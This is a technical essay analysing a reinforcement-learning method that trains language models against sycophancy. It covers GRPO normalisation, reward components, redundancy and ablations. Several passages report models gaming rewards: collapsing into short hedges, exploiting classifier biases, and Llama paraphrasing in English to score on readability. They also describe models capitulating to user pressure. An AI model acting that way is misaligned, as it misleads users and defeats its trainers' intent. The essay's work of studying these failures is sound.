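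R_pos applies only in the C' cells, which gives Mohsin and colleagues a candidate for k, but a passage can support the opposite side without contradicting the claim. The laureate's claim about poverty and security can be true even if the C' passage is right about cost and labour supply, and a sensible answer might be that basic income would reduce poverty but costs too much. Setting k to 1 would penalise that answer for conceding a point that is compatible with its passage. The filter misses this problem because it compares the two baselines only with each other, not with the claim. A better k would be the probability that the matching baseline contradicts the claim, which the same NLI classifier could estimate once for each question and passage.

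Ordinary conversations don't include a passage chosen to support one side, so the trainer would have to judge whether each user's claim conflicts with the best available evidence. Mistakes matter more when most users are right. Suppose 80% of claims are correct, and a detector flags 90% of the false claims but also 10% of the correct ones. Of every 100 claims, it flags 18 false ones and 8 correct ones, so the model would lose reward for accepting a correct claim in nearly a third of flagged cases. A trainer who can do much better than this often knows enough to reward the right answer directly. The penalty is most useful where recognising a false claim is easier than judging a complete answer, as when a user thinks muscle turns into fat.

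## Where the training signal comes from

GRPO compares only completions of the same prompt, so R_p, R_c and R_g are useful only when their values differ across the four completions the model wrote.

### Exact ties and near ties

Since four identical rewards teach the model nothing, one might expect four nearly identical ones to teach it almost nothing. Mohsin and colleagues write that the advantages vanish as the standard deviation approaches zero. But GRPO divides by that standard deviation, which cancels the shrinkage:

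| Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.005 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.0043 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In each of the first three rows, the squared advantages add up to 4. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that the total is the same for every group that isn't exactly tied. Programs usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant of 0.0001 would shrink the advantages in the second row by only 2%. The signal therefore stays at nearly full strength as the rewards converge and disappears only when they are practically identical.

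Near ties can't occur when a checker marks every answer right or wrong. In a group of four answers that includes both marks, the standard deviation is either 0.43 or 0.5. Most components here are classifier probabilities, which can differ by any amount, however small. Suppose all four completions agree with the Nobel laureate against the passage, and the classifier gives c as 0.97, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98. Training on R_p alone would then promote the first and third answers as strongly as if they had rejected basic income. If such differences are random, their effects mostly cancel over many groups and only slow training. If they come from a systematic error, such as a lower score for longer answers, the model learns to exploit the error.

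Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a reward model's graded, noisy scores. Dropping the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares pairs of answers, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative-writing prompts from another test, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. In mathematics, where the rewards were 0 or 1, the division made little difference. A reward built from classifier probabilities is closer to the reward model's scores.

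Near ties also change what the weights in a decomposed reward do. Take a reward made of two components, δA + (1 − δ)B. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) expands its variance within a group:

δ² · Var(A) + (1 − δ)² · Var(B) + 2δ(1 − δ) · Cov(A, B)

When A is tied, only the term with Var(B) remains, so B can restore the signal that A has lost. But the division cancels B's weight, so even at a weight of 0.01, B alone determines the advantages, at full size. Suppose four completions endorse the laureate's claim equally and one of them contains a hedging phrase. The hedge flag in R_g slightly lowers that completion's reward, which gives it an advantage of −1.73 and each of the three plain endorsements +0.58. The update makes plain capitulation more likely, although the penalty was meant to discourage capitulation.

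### When low spread does slow training

The idea that a small spread silences training is correct for methods that don't divide by it. With only the mean subtracted, rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 give advantages of ±0.005, a hundredth of what 0 and 1 give. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general limit of this kind. Let V be the model's average reward on a prompt. The gradient of V is the change in the model's parameters that would raise V fastest, and its size satisfies

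‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · s^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output, γ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters, and s is the standard deviation of the reward over the answers the model might write. If s falls by a factor of 100, the limit falls by a factor of about 22.

The limit applies however low V is. A model that almost always agrees with the laureate would receive a poor reward but have almost no gradient to improve it. Razin and colleagues proved a similar result for PPO, an older and widely used algorithm. In three of the seven datasets they tested with the small models GPT-2 and T5, they also found many prompts where rewards were poor and varied little, and reinforcement learning barely improved the answers to those prompts.

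In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to reward models. They built a reward that ranked every pair of answers correctly but shrank its values by a factor of 1,000 on half of the prompts. The small model Pythia-2.8B improved more slowly with this reward than with less accurate rewards that spread the scores of its answers more widely. Early in training, after half a pass through the prompts, a reward's variance predicted the true improvement better than its accuracy did, and an average of the two predicted it better still.

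That experiment used RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so shrinking all the rewards on a prompt by the same factor would leave the advantages nearly unchanged, and the slowdown should largely disappear. Razin and colleagues didn't test the shrunken reward under GRPO. They ran GRPO in a separate comparison of four public reward models, where Pythia-1B improved most with the one that had the least variance. For a sycophancy reward trained with GRPO, the cause of the reward differences within a group matters more than their size.

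A trainer can also keep some normalisation without magnifying near ties by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many prompts. *Many Right Answers* compares this method with GRPO's rule. With a batch standard deviation of 0.3, the near tie of 0.50 and 0.51 gives advantages of about ±0.017 instead of ±1. Groups with large reward differences then dominate the update, which seems more suitable when the rewards come from an imperfect classifier.

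### How often a group contains both kinds of answer

Whatever scaling is used, a sycophantic answer can be compared with a sound one only if the group contains both. Suppose each answer is sycophantic with probability p, independently of the others. All the answers in a group of four are then of the same kind with probability p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴, which is about 66% when p is 0.9.

| Share of answers that are sycophantic | Groups of 4 with one kind | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
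|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 3% | 89% | 78% | 61% |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the same formula for right and wrong answers. They apply it to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B had solved each one. They find that 59% of groups of four would contain only right or only wrong answers, as would 17% of groups of 64.

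The 3% row is realistic for sycophancy. On factual questions, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B changed its position under pressure in 2.9% of cases, by Mohsin and colleagues' measure. The true share of groups with only one kind of response is probably above 89%, because some prompts provoke sycophancy more than others. In the extreme case, the model would always give in on 3% of prompts and never on the rest, and no group would be mixed.

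When a group's completions are all sound or all sycophantic, right-or-wrong rewards contribute nothing to what the model learns, but graded rewards still produce a full-size update based on other differences between the completions. Suppose all four completions reject basic income, and one repeats the baseline's figures while another adds an argument about inflation. R_c is higher for the first, so training favours it. At a sycophancy rate of 3%, roughly nine groups in ten would train the model to prefer the sound answer most like the baseline, and only one in ten would compare a sound answer with a sycophantic one. A better reward would make the updates from those nine groups less harmful, but it couldn't give them a sycophantic answer to compare against.

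When every answer in a group is correct, changing what the answers are compared with could restore the training signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds artificial samples with a reward of zero to these groups. With four correct answers and one artificial sample, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +0.45 instead of 0. Adding more artificial samples increases the advantage further, but according to the paper, larger advantages don't mean better performance.

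A mirrored version for sycophancy, extrapolated from the original method, would add the stored baseline, with a reward of 1, to a group of four capitulations that each score 0. Each capitulation would then get an advantage of about −0.45. The risk is that lowering the probability of four sycophantic answers raises the probability of everything else the model might write, including nonsense, unless training also raises the baseline's probability.

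### The six cells are separate groups

In an appendix, Mohsin and colleagues instead say that learning is driven by the variance in reward across the six basic-income cells. They list one untrained answer for each cell and rate its reward as high or low. This contradicts their method section, where they normalise rewards separately within each cell's four completions, so a reward in one cell never affects the advantages in another.

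Suppose every completion in the C cells follows the passage and scores 0.9, while every completion in the C' cells gives in and scores 0.1:

| Cells | Reward of every completion | Advantage within each cell | Advantage if the six cells formed one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, supporting basic income | 0.9 | 0 | +1 |
| C', opposing it | 0.1 | 0 | −1 |

The model learns nothing from the reward, even though the variance across cells is as large as these scores allow. Pooling the cells would produce a signal against giving in, but it would be a poor method. If correct answers scored 0.9 under C but 0.6 under C' because the prompt was harder, pooling would make the correct answers under C' less probable. GRPO avoids this by comparing only completions of the same prompt.

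Mohsin and colleagues also use this variance to justify their filter on the baselines. Another reason for the filter is that, within a C' cell, a completion that agrees with the laureate and one that rejects basic income get clearly different values of c only if the baseline takes a side. The six cells still jointly influence the final model, because every update changes the same parameters. A habit of opposing the user would raise the reward in C' cells and lower it in C cells, provided the groups in both sometimes contain an answer of each kind.

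### The collapse into short answers

The first version of Mohsin and colleagues' training failed. By step 400, the average completion had shrunk to under 60 tokens, and the policy was converging on brief hedges. The KL divergence from the reference model reached 0.74. They explain that very short answers earn equally low rewards, so rewards within each group no longer differ and learning stops.

That doesn't explain why the answers became short. GRPO makes a completion more probable only if it scores above its group's mean, so short answers can't have taken over by being uniformly bad. The rising divergence also indicates that the model was still changing. If the rewards had tied, only the KL penalty would have remained, which pulls the model back towards the reference.

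More likely, short answers scored slightly better than long ones. A vague sentence gets nearly the full R_p, and a short one contains fewer additions that could lower R_c. If the hedge detector missed the vagueness, even a tiny difference in score would have produced full-size advantages.

The remedy was a multiplier that sets the reward to zero for any completion under 60 words. Four short answers would all score zero and still tie, so the multiplier doesn't ensure some spread within each group, although Mohsin and colleagues write that it does. It can also turn a near tie into an exact one. It discourages short answers only while the model still writes some longer ones with a positive reward, so it can help prevent a collapse but can't reverse a complete one.

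Scores can also fall below zero. With every weight set to 1, Mohsin and colleagues' formula for opinion questions gives about −1.8 to a long completion that agrees with the laureate and has e = 0.01, c = 0.97, u = 0.95 and no hedge. In a group with three such answers and one short one, the short answer has the highest reward and an advantage of +1.73. The rule can therefore encourage the short answers it was meant to prevent in the cells where the model usually gives in. Giving short answers a score below the minimum of the other components would avoid this, although four short answers would still tie.

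The later versions were stable, so the changes worked. But it is unclear how much the length rule contributed, because Mohsin and colleagues also blame the divergence of 0.74 on a KL coefficient that was too low. A run that changed only one of the two would have separated their effects.

### The supervised warm-up

Before GRPO, Mohsin and colleagues fine-tune the model to reproduce the stored baselines. The loss is the average of −log π(b | ∅, C, Q) over both passages, so the model learns to answer from the passage when there is no pressure. The fine-tuned model is both the starting point for GRPO and the reference model for the KL penalty. They say this step is meant to establish evidence-based answers, so that the model doesn't have to learn basic formatting during GRPO.

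A warm-up can also make mixed groups more common. If a model agrees with the laureate 99% of the time, about 96% of groups of four answers contain only one kind. At 70% agreement, about 25% do. In 2023 experiments by Razin and colleagues, a supervised phase reduced the number of prompts with little spread. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts was enough for later reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

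Mohsin and colleagues' warm-up made mixed groups more common, but it did so by making the model more sycophantic. On opinion questions under the strongest pressure, Llama 3.1 8B kept its position 88.7% of the time before the warm-up and 74.1% after it. If those rates applied equally to every prompt, the share of groups with only one kind of answer would have fallen from about 62% to 31%. The contradiction score between answers under low and high pressure also rose from 0.030 to 0.143, although the accompanying text describes a modest improvement. This is probably because the warm-up contained no pressured prompts, so it didn't teach the model to resist them.

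Training without the warm-up gave worse results on all four main measures. The same contradiction score ended at 0.118, compared with 0.031 for the full method. This is good evidence that the warm-up helped, but it doesn't show why, because removing the warm-up changes the starting point, the reference for the KL penalty and the mix of answers in each group at once.

The warm-up also seems to conflict with the length rule. The baselines are short (about 44 words in the basic-income example), so if the model had learned their style, many of its completions at the start of GRPO would fall under the 60-word minimum and tie at exactly zero. The final model's answers are much longer, so it didn't stay under the minimum. Using longer baselines, or setting the minimum below their current length, would remove the conflict.

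### Dropping groups with little spread

Many trainers discard uninformative groups of answers and sample new ones. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does this when the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong. Bay and Yearick compared it with ordinary GRPO in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, which replaced the language model with a single adjustable success rate for each prompt. DAPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts fastest, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples.

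For sycophancy, the number of completions a trainer has to sample depends on how rare the minority answer is. If 10% or 90% of answers are sycophantic, the trainer has to draw about three groups of four to get one with both sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. At 3%, it takes nearly nine groups, or about 35 completions. The number rises as training succeeds, because sycophantic answers become rarer.

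DAPO's rule would remove few groups under a decomposed reward, since classifier probabilities are rarely equal. Ranking the groups by reward variance suits this reward better. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompts with the highest reward variance until they made up a chosen share of the total, which improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding.

Wang and colleagues also explain why keeping low-variance prompts can be harmful. They sorted prompts into six equal groups by variance and measured what drove the updates. The reward's contribution grew with the variance, while the contribution from the KL penalty and a similar term stayed constant. On low-variance prompts, the updates therefore came mainly from terms that don't depend on the task. They argue that this makes a model's reasoning look much the same whatever the input. That fault resembles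 evidence blindness, although their experiments didn't involve sycophancy.

Variance is still an imperfect guide for this reward. The hedge flag is either 0 or 1, so a group where two sound answers contain a hedging word could have more variance than one where a single answer partly gives in. A more direct filter could use the separate components, keeping groups where c is high for some completions and low for others, since those contain both a reversal of the baseline and an answer that doesn't contradict it.

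Any such filter also discards the prompts on which the model always gives in to pressure, where it most needs training. A trainer could recover some of them by sampling more completions, or by including sound answers to prompts that apply pressure in the warm-up.

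## When components measure the same thing twice

Mohsin and colleagues call their five-part reward "non-redundant by construction". Whether they are right depends on the kind of redundancy. A component is algebraically redundant if the other components determine its value. It is statistically redundant if it rises and falls with the others on the answers the model writes, even though the formulas differ. It is behaviourally redundant if training without it produces much the same model. A component can be redundant in one sense but not another. For example, removing an exact copy of a component can still change the trained model, because the measurement it duplicated then has less weight in the reward.

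### Which answers stay tied

A new component adds information only if it separates answers that the existing components score the same. The table shows five possible answers to the laureate when the passage opposes basic income. Every probability is 0 or 1, as it would be if the classifier were certain about each answer.

| Answer | R_p = 1 − c | R_c = e | R_pos = e − c | R_g = h + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
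| Repeats the baseline's case against basic income | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejects basic income for a new reason | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only remarks on gift cards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Says both sides have merit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agrees with the laureate | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

R_p separates answers that agree with the laureate from all the others. Adding R_c distinguishes the answer that repeats the baseline, and adding R_g distinguishes the one that says both sides have merit. R_pos takes three different values, but it doesn't separate any answers that R_p and R_c leave tied. The new argument and the remark on gift cards are tied on every component, so no choice of weights could make training prefer the argument. Separating them would require a new measurement, such as whether the answer states the baseline's position.

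Overlapping components can still be useful. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trains coding models with separate rewards for valid syntax, successful compilation, running without errors and passing every test. A program that passes every test also meets the other three conditions, so those rewards add nothing when all the programs pass. When they all fail the tests, the other rewards still distinguish a program that runs from one with a syntax error. R_pos never adds a distinction like this to R_p and R_c.

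A component's usefulness also depends on whether it varies within a group. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so a component that is constant within a group contributes nothing to the advantage, whatever its weight. In one medical training run described in *RuACT* (2026), 60.88% of the observations of a criterion were inactive because either all the sampled answers met the criterion or none did. R_pos is constant in every C cell because it is always zero there by design.

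### Five terms, four measurements

The fifth component, R_q, applies only to mathematics and physics. Mohsin and colleagues describe it as an anchor for factual correctness, but its formula is the same as R_c's, so the two components give every answer the same score. In the C' cells, R_pos is redundant as well:

R_pos = e − c = R_c + R_p − 1

The effect on the total depends on the weights, which Mohsin and colleagues write as α, β, γ, ε and δ. (These letters have nothing to do with their uses in earlier formulas.) For mathematics and physics, the total is

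R = αR_q + βR_c + γR_p + εR_pos − δR_g

For opinion and political science there is no R_q, and R_p takes over its weight:

R = (α + γ)R_p + βR_c + εR_pos − δR_g

Substituting the four measurements into the first formula gives, for a C' cell,

αe + βe + γ(1 − c) + ε(e − c) − δ(h + u) = (α + β + ε)e − (γ + ε)c − δ(h + u) + γ

The other three cases work the same way:

| Questions | Evidence | Total reward | With every weight set to 1 |
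|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, physics | C' | (α + β + ε)e − (γ + ε)c − δ(h + u) + γ | 3e − 2c − (h + u) + 1 |
| Mathematics, physics | C | (α + β)e − γc − δ(h + u) + γ | 2e − c − (h + u) + 1 |
| Opinion, political science | C' | (β + ε)e − (α + γ + ε)c − δ(h + u) + α + γ | 2e − 3c − (h + u) + 2 |
| Opinion, political science | C | βe − (α + γ)c − δ(h + u) + α + γ | e − 2c − (h + u) + 2 |

The five terms therefore rest on four measurements, and two of those, h and u, always have the same weight. The constant at the end cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, unless the 60-word minimum sets some of the group's rewards to zero. R_q and R_pos only change how much e and c count in particular cells. That may be worth doing, but it would be simpler to set those weights directly.

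For the same answer, the mathematics formula gives a total that differs from the opinion formula's by α(e + c − 1), which is −α times the neutral probability. The "factual correctness" term, R_q, therefore lowers the reward for answers that the classifier rates as neutral, without checking facts. Answers that add material tend to be neutral, so R_q could penalise a correct proof because the baseline used a different one.

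Mohsin and colleagues argue that the components aren't redundant because capitulation lowers R_p and R_pos but may leave R_c intact. This can't happen, because e can't exceed 1 − c, so R_c can't exceed R_p. If an answer agrees with the laureate and has c = 0.97, its R_c is at most 0.03. They also say that ignoring the passage lowers R_c and R_pos but may leave R_p intact. This can happen only if the answer is largely neutral towards the baseline, because the difference between R_p and R_c is the neutral probability. An answer that ignores the cost figures and endorses basic income scores low on all three.

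### Components that vary together

Components with different formulas can still overlap in practice. If every completion in a group clearly follows from the baseline or clearly contradicts it, e is high exactly when c is low, and R_p and R_c rank the completions the same way. Mohsin and colleagues' example comes close to this. They rate each component high, medium or low for the six untrained answers about basic income. R_p and R_c have the same rating for five of the six, and R_g is the reverse of R_p for all six. These ratings are illustrative, and at least one is doubtful. They rate R_p low for the reply that "both positions have validity", but a neutral reply should score high on R_p and low on R_c.

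R_p and R_c probably vary more independently on the trained model's answers, because the gap between them is the neutral probability. That probability seems to have been high on factual questions. But if it was high mainly because the answers added material to their baselines, the two components differ mostly in how they treat additions, which has little to do with pressure.

R_pos is fully redundant because R_p and R_c together determine it exactly, but checking the components in pairs would not reveal this. Across the four completions given invented values of e and c earlier, R_pos correlates at 0.87 with R_p and 0.84 with R_c. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a criterion more weight if it varies widely within the group and less if it correlates with other criteria. Applied to R_p, R_c and R_pos on these four completions, this rule would still give R_pos about 15% of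 the weight. Predicting each component from all the others at once would reveal the redundancy, because the prediction for R_pos would be perfect.

Double counting seems to matter when criteria are used to judge answers. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, compare it to a doctor treating two blood tests for inflammation as independent evidence. They had GPT-4o use a list of criteria to choose the better of two answers. Adjusting the weights for correlation, instead of weighting every criterion equally, raised its accuracy from 70.0% to 73.3% on one benchmark and from 71.2% to 73.7% on another. The first gain is only about 12 of 350 pairs, but the second benchmark has roughly 10,200 pairs.

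But criteria can be correlated without being duplicates, because good answers tend to meet many different requirements at once. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a single estimate of overall quality explained 72.8% to 85.3% of the information that pairs of criteria shared. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) removes only criteria with identical wording, partly because merging similar ones could reduce their influence on the judgement. Even by this cautious standard, R_q should be removed and its weight added openly to R_c.

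Under GRPO, a duplicate changes the share of the update that each measurement controls. With every weight set to 1, e counts three times as much as the hedge flag in the C' cells for mathematics, but only as much as the flag in the C cells for opinion questions. The duplicate doesn't make the overall update larger, because correlated components also increase the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. As Hu and colleagues point out, the variance of a summed reward includes the covariance of every pair of components.

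### Removing one component at a time

Mohsin and colleagues tested whether the components affect different behaviours by retraining Llama 3.1 8B several times, leaving out one component each time. They report four scores: pressure (how much answers under low and high pressure contradict each other), fidelity (the average of e), separation (how much answers under C and C' contradict each other) and agreement (the average of R_g).

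| Training | Pressure (lower is better) | Fidelity (higher is better) | Separation (higher is better) | Agreement (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.0312 | 0.1821 | 0.4214 | 0.0000 |
| Without R_p | 0.1547 | 0.1748 | 0.4081 | 0.0074 |
| Without R_c | 0.0481 | 0.0934 | 0.4127 | 0.0000 |
| Without R_pos | 0.0374 | 0.1712 | 0.2431 | 0.0000 |
| Without R_g | 0.0341 | 0.1834 | 0.4188 | 0.2871 |
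| Without R_q | 0.0398 | 0.1517 | 0.4173 | 0.0000 |
| Without the supervised warm-up | 0.1183 | 0.0841 | 0.2014 | 0.0934 |

Removing any one component mainly worsens one score, whereas removing the warm-up worsens all four. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that the components target "independent behavioural dimensions". They consider R_c and R_q especially informative because the two have the same formula, but removing each has a different effect. They take this to show that the comparison a component enforces matters more than the NLI calculation.

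The figures for R_c and R_q suggest a simpler explanation, which is that removing R_q takes away some of the weight on e. We would expect that to have a weaker version of the effect of removing R_c. Removing R_q worsened the same three scores, by about a third to a half as much, and neither removal changed the agreement score. R_q applies to only two of the four subject areas.

The algebra shows more exactly what each removal does. Leave R_g aside and put answers on a scale where one that contradicts the baseline scores 0 and one that follows from it scores 1. A neutral answer then scores B/(A + B), where A is the total weight on e and B the total weight on c. GRPO ignores constants and overall scale, so within a cell this one number describes everything that R_p, R_c, R_pos and R_q do together, apart from how much they count relative to R_g. With every weight in the full reward set to 1,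 the neutral answer's score is:

| Removed | Mathematics, physics: C | Mathematics, physics: C' | Opinion, political science: C | Opinion, political science: C' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| R_p | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 |
| R_c | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| R_pos | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| R_q | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Removing R_p eliminates c from the reward in the C cells, so a neutral answer there scores no better than one that contradicts the baseline. Removing R_c eliminates e from the C cells for opinion and political science. In all other cells, these two removals only change the balance between e and c. Removing R_pos or R_q never eliminates a measurement, so a lower score after either removal can't mean that the reward lost a distinction between answers. Removing R_g eliminates h and u everywhere, which makes it the clearest evidence of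 a separate behaviour, though that behaviour may just be hedging.

Two results are hard to explain. If the weights are equal, removing R_pos hardly changes the treatment of neutral answers, yet the separation score fell from 0.42 to 0.24. Removing R_pos also makes R_g count for more in the C' cells, but it isn't obvious why that would make answers under C and C' more alike. Removing R_p left the pressure score at 0.155, slightly worse than the 0.143 measured after the warm-up and before GRPO, even though e and c were both still in the reward in the C' cells, where pressure and evidence conflict. Unequal weights or chance might explain either result, but Mohsin and colleagues report neither their weights nor how much the scores vary between repeated runs.

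Removing components one at a time can also make a measurement seem less important than it is. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly drops criteria during training to make a reward harder to exploit. If a requirement appears in r criteria and each is dropped independently with probability f, the requirement disappears completely with a probability of only f^r. In the C' cells for mathematics, e appears in R_q, R_c and R_pos, so dropping each component half the time would remove e completely only 12.5% of the time. In the paper's experiments, a stronger judge that played no part in training scored models higher when similar criteria were dropped as a block than when criteria were dropped independently, in both subject areas and at every model size tested.

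When removing a component changes nothing, the result is also ambiguous. *CDRRM* (2026) reports that deleting some automatically generated criteria changed a judge's accuracy by at most 0.42%, and takes this as confirmation that many were redundant. But deleting criteria unrelated to quality could have had the same effect.

### Experiments that could settle the question

The easiest test is to split the scores of Mohsin and colleagues' existing models by subject and evidence context, which needs no new training. If removing R_p mainly weakens resistance to pressure, the pressure score should worsen most in the C' cells, where giving in means contradicting the passage. If the loss of c matters more, the score should worsen most in the C cells. Removing R_c should reduce fidelity most on opinion and political science, because R_q still rewards e in mathematics and physics.

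A second experiment would drop R_pos and R_q but add their weights to e and c in the cells where they applied, keeping the constants the same. Every completion would then get the same reward as before. The separation score should return to about 0.42, and any remaining difference would show how much results vary between runs. If that variation were around 0.01, many of the smaller differences in the ablation table would be too small to distinguish from it.

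The researchers would have to remove e and c separately, each from every component that uses it, to find out whether e and c support different behaviours. If they do, removing c should mainly harm resistance to pressure and removing e should mainly harm fidelity. If each removal harmed both scores, the components would be less independent than Mohsin and colleagues claim.

Removing a measurement also gives the remaining ones more influence. Shuffling its scores instead, a control used in *RuACT*, avoids this. The researchers split criteria that every answer met into narrower ones, which shared the original criterion's weight. The new scores agreed with an independent judge 60.77% of the time, compared with 57.74% for the original criteria and 53.62% when the researchers shuffled the narrower criteria's scores. In training with the sycophancy reward, a trainer could shuffle the values of e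 among the four completions in each group. This would keep e's weight and spread but destroy its information, so a comparison with ordinary training would show what that information contributes.

### Are different totals guaranteed?

In an appendix, Mohsin and colleagues go further and say that sycophantic and sound answers are "guaranteed to receive different total rewards" as long as at least one component differs. They say this holds because their ablations establish that the components aren't redundant. But the ablations compare average scores after training, so they can't guarantee anything about two particular answers. Two answers can also differ in one component and still get the same total, because another component may offset the difference. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that when GRPO adds components before normalising them, many different combinations of component scores lead to the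 same advantage.

Non-redundancy would also be an odd basis for such a guarantee. In a C' cell, an answer that agrees with the laureate scores far below one that repeats the baseline because R_p, R_c and R_pos overlap, so they all fall together. If the components varied independently, a low score on one would more often be offset by a high score on another, and the totals would be more likely to match.

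## Adding the components into one score

Because Mohsin and colleagues add their weighted components and GRPO uses only the total, a merit in one component can offset a fault in another. A smaller reward makes this easier to follow:

R = e − c − 0.5h

The combined score rewards entailment by the baseline and penalises contradiction and hedging. The table uses invented values to show the score for four completions in the cell with the Nobel laureate and the passage against basic income.

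| Completion | e | c | h | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects basic income, citing the figures | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.88 | +1.38 |
| Rejects it but calls the evidence limited | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Only remarks on gift cards | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Agrees with the laureate | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.96 | −1.44 |

The second completion follows the evidence but adds a caution, and the third is irrelevant. The second scores higher on entailment, but the hedging penalty cancels that lead, so training treats the two alike.

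Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that this happens in general when GRPO adds components before normalising them. If the other completions in the group are held fixed, a completion affects its own reward and the group's mean and standard deviation only through its total, so every combination of components with the same total gets the same advantage. Here, any completion without a hedge and with e equal to c has a total of 0, including one where the classifier can't decide and gives both 0.45.

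Changing the hedging weight only moves the tie to other completions. At a weight of 0.4, the cautious rejection scores 0.1, which is higher than the remark on gift cards but the same as a completion with e = 0.15, c = 0.05 and no hedge. At a weight of 0.6, the remark on gift cards scores higher than the cautious rejection. Ties aren't wrong in themselves, since any single score has to trade one quality against another. But a fixed weight applies the same trade to every answer, and a hedge in a sound answer matters much less than having no answer at all.

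### When one component drowns out the rest

The weights also don't determine how much each component influences training. That depends on how much the component varies within a group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, give a formula for the correlation between a component R_i and the advantage A:

Corr(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σ · σ_i)

Here σ_i is the component's standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and X_i is the sum of the component's covariances with the other components. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, because the advantage is the total shifted and rescaled, and the covariance of R_i with the total is σ_i² + X_i. The theorem assumes a very large group, but the same formula holds in a small one if all the quantities are computed from that group.

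If the components are uncorrelated, X_i is zero and the formula reduces to σ_i/σ. For example, if the reward is e − h and two of the four completions in a group hedge, the hedging flag h has a standard deviation of 0.5. If e has a standard deviation of 0.05 and is uncorrelated with h, the total's standard deviation is √(0.25 + 0.0025), or about 0.502. The correlation with the advantage is then 0.995 for the hedging penalty and 0.10 for entailment. Hedging therefore accounts for 99% of the variation in the advantages, which is the square of its correlation.

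If the flag's weight is halved, its correlation with the total score is still 0.98, compared with 0.20 for the other component. A weight of 0.1 would make the two correlations equal in this group but not in others, because the flag's standard deviation depends on how many completions hedge. It falls to 0.43 when one in four hedges and to zero when all or none do. Mohsin and colleagues chose their weights through ablations but don't report how much each component varied, so it is unclear which components controlled their updates.

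Ichihara and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They used two rewards, BLEURT for accuracy and jReadability for readability. Throughout the training of Sarashina, a Japanese model, the readability score varied more than the accuracy score. The table gives scores before training, after GRPO and after MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's, first for GRPO and then for MO-GRPO.

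| Model | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina 2.2 3B | 0.66, 0.62, 0.69 | 0.70, 0.86, 0.76 | 66.0%, 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.67, 0.65, 0.67 | 0.66, 0.74, 0.67 | 53.0%, 88.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65, 0.60, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.90, 0.69 | 35.6%, 68.8% |

Under GRPO, Llama first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese altogether. When asked to translate a sentence about technology changing people's lives, it paraphrased the sentence in simple English, which scored 0.99 for readability. The other two models lost some accuracy, but the judge still preferred their translations to the originals.

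Unequal variation was only part of the cause. The readability measure also gave nearly full marks to text in the wrong language, and restricting those marks to Japanese text would have closed that loophole. A word-based hedge detector has a similar weakness. If it dominates the reward, a model can earn most of the available gain by avoiding certain words, whatever position it takes.

### Normalising each component separately

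Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, also normalise before adding. Their method has three steps:

1. For each component, subtract its mean within the group and divide by its standard deviation within the group.
2. Multiply each result by the component's weight and add them up.
3. Normalise these sums over the whole batch of prompts.

The third step keeps the advantages from growing as the trainer adds components. Without it, training occasionally failed to converge.

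The weights have to come in the second step, because the first step would cancel them. Ichihara and colleagues prove a version of this for MO-GRPO, where multiplying a component by any positive number leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Their Theorem 2 also shows that K uncorrelated components each correlate with the advantage at 1/√K. For e and the hedge flag, the correlations of 0.10 and 0.995 both become 0.71.

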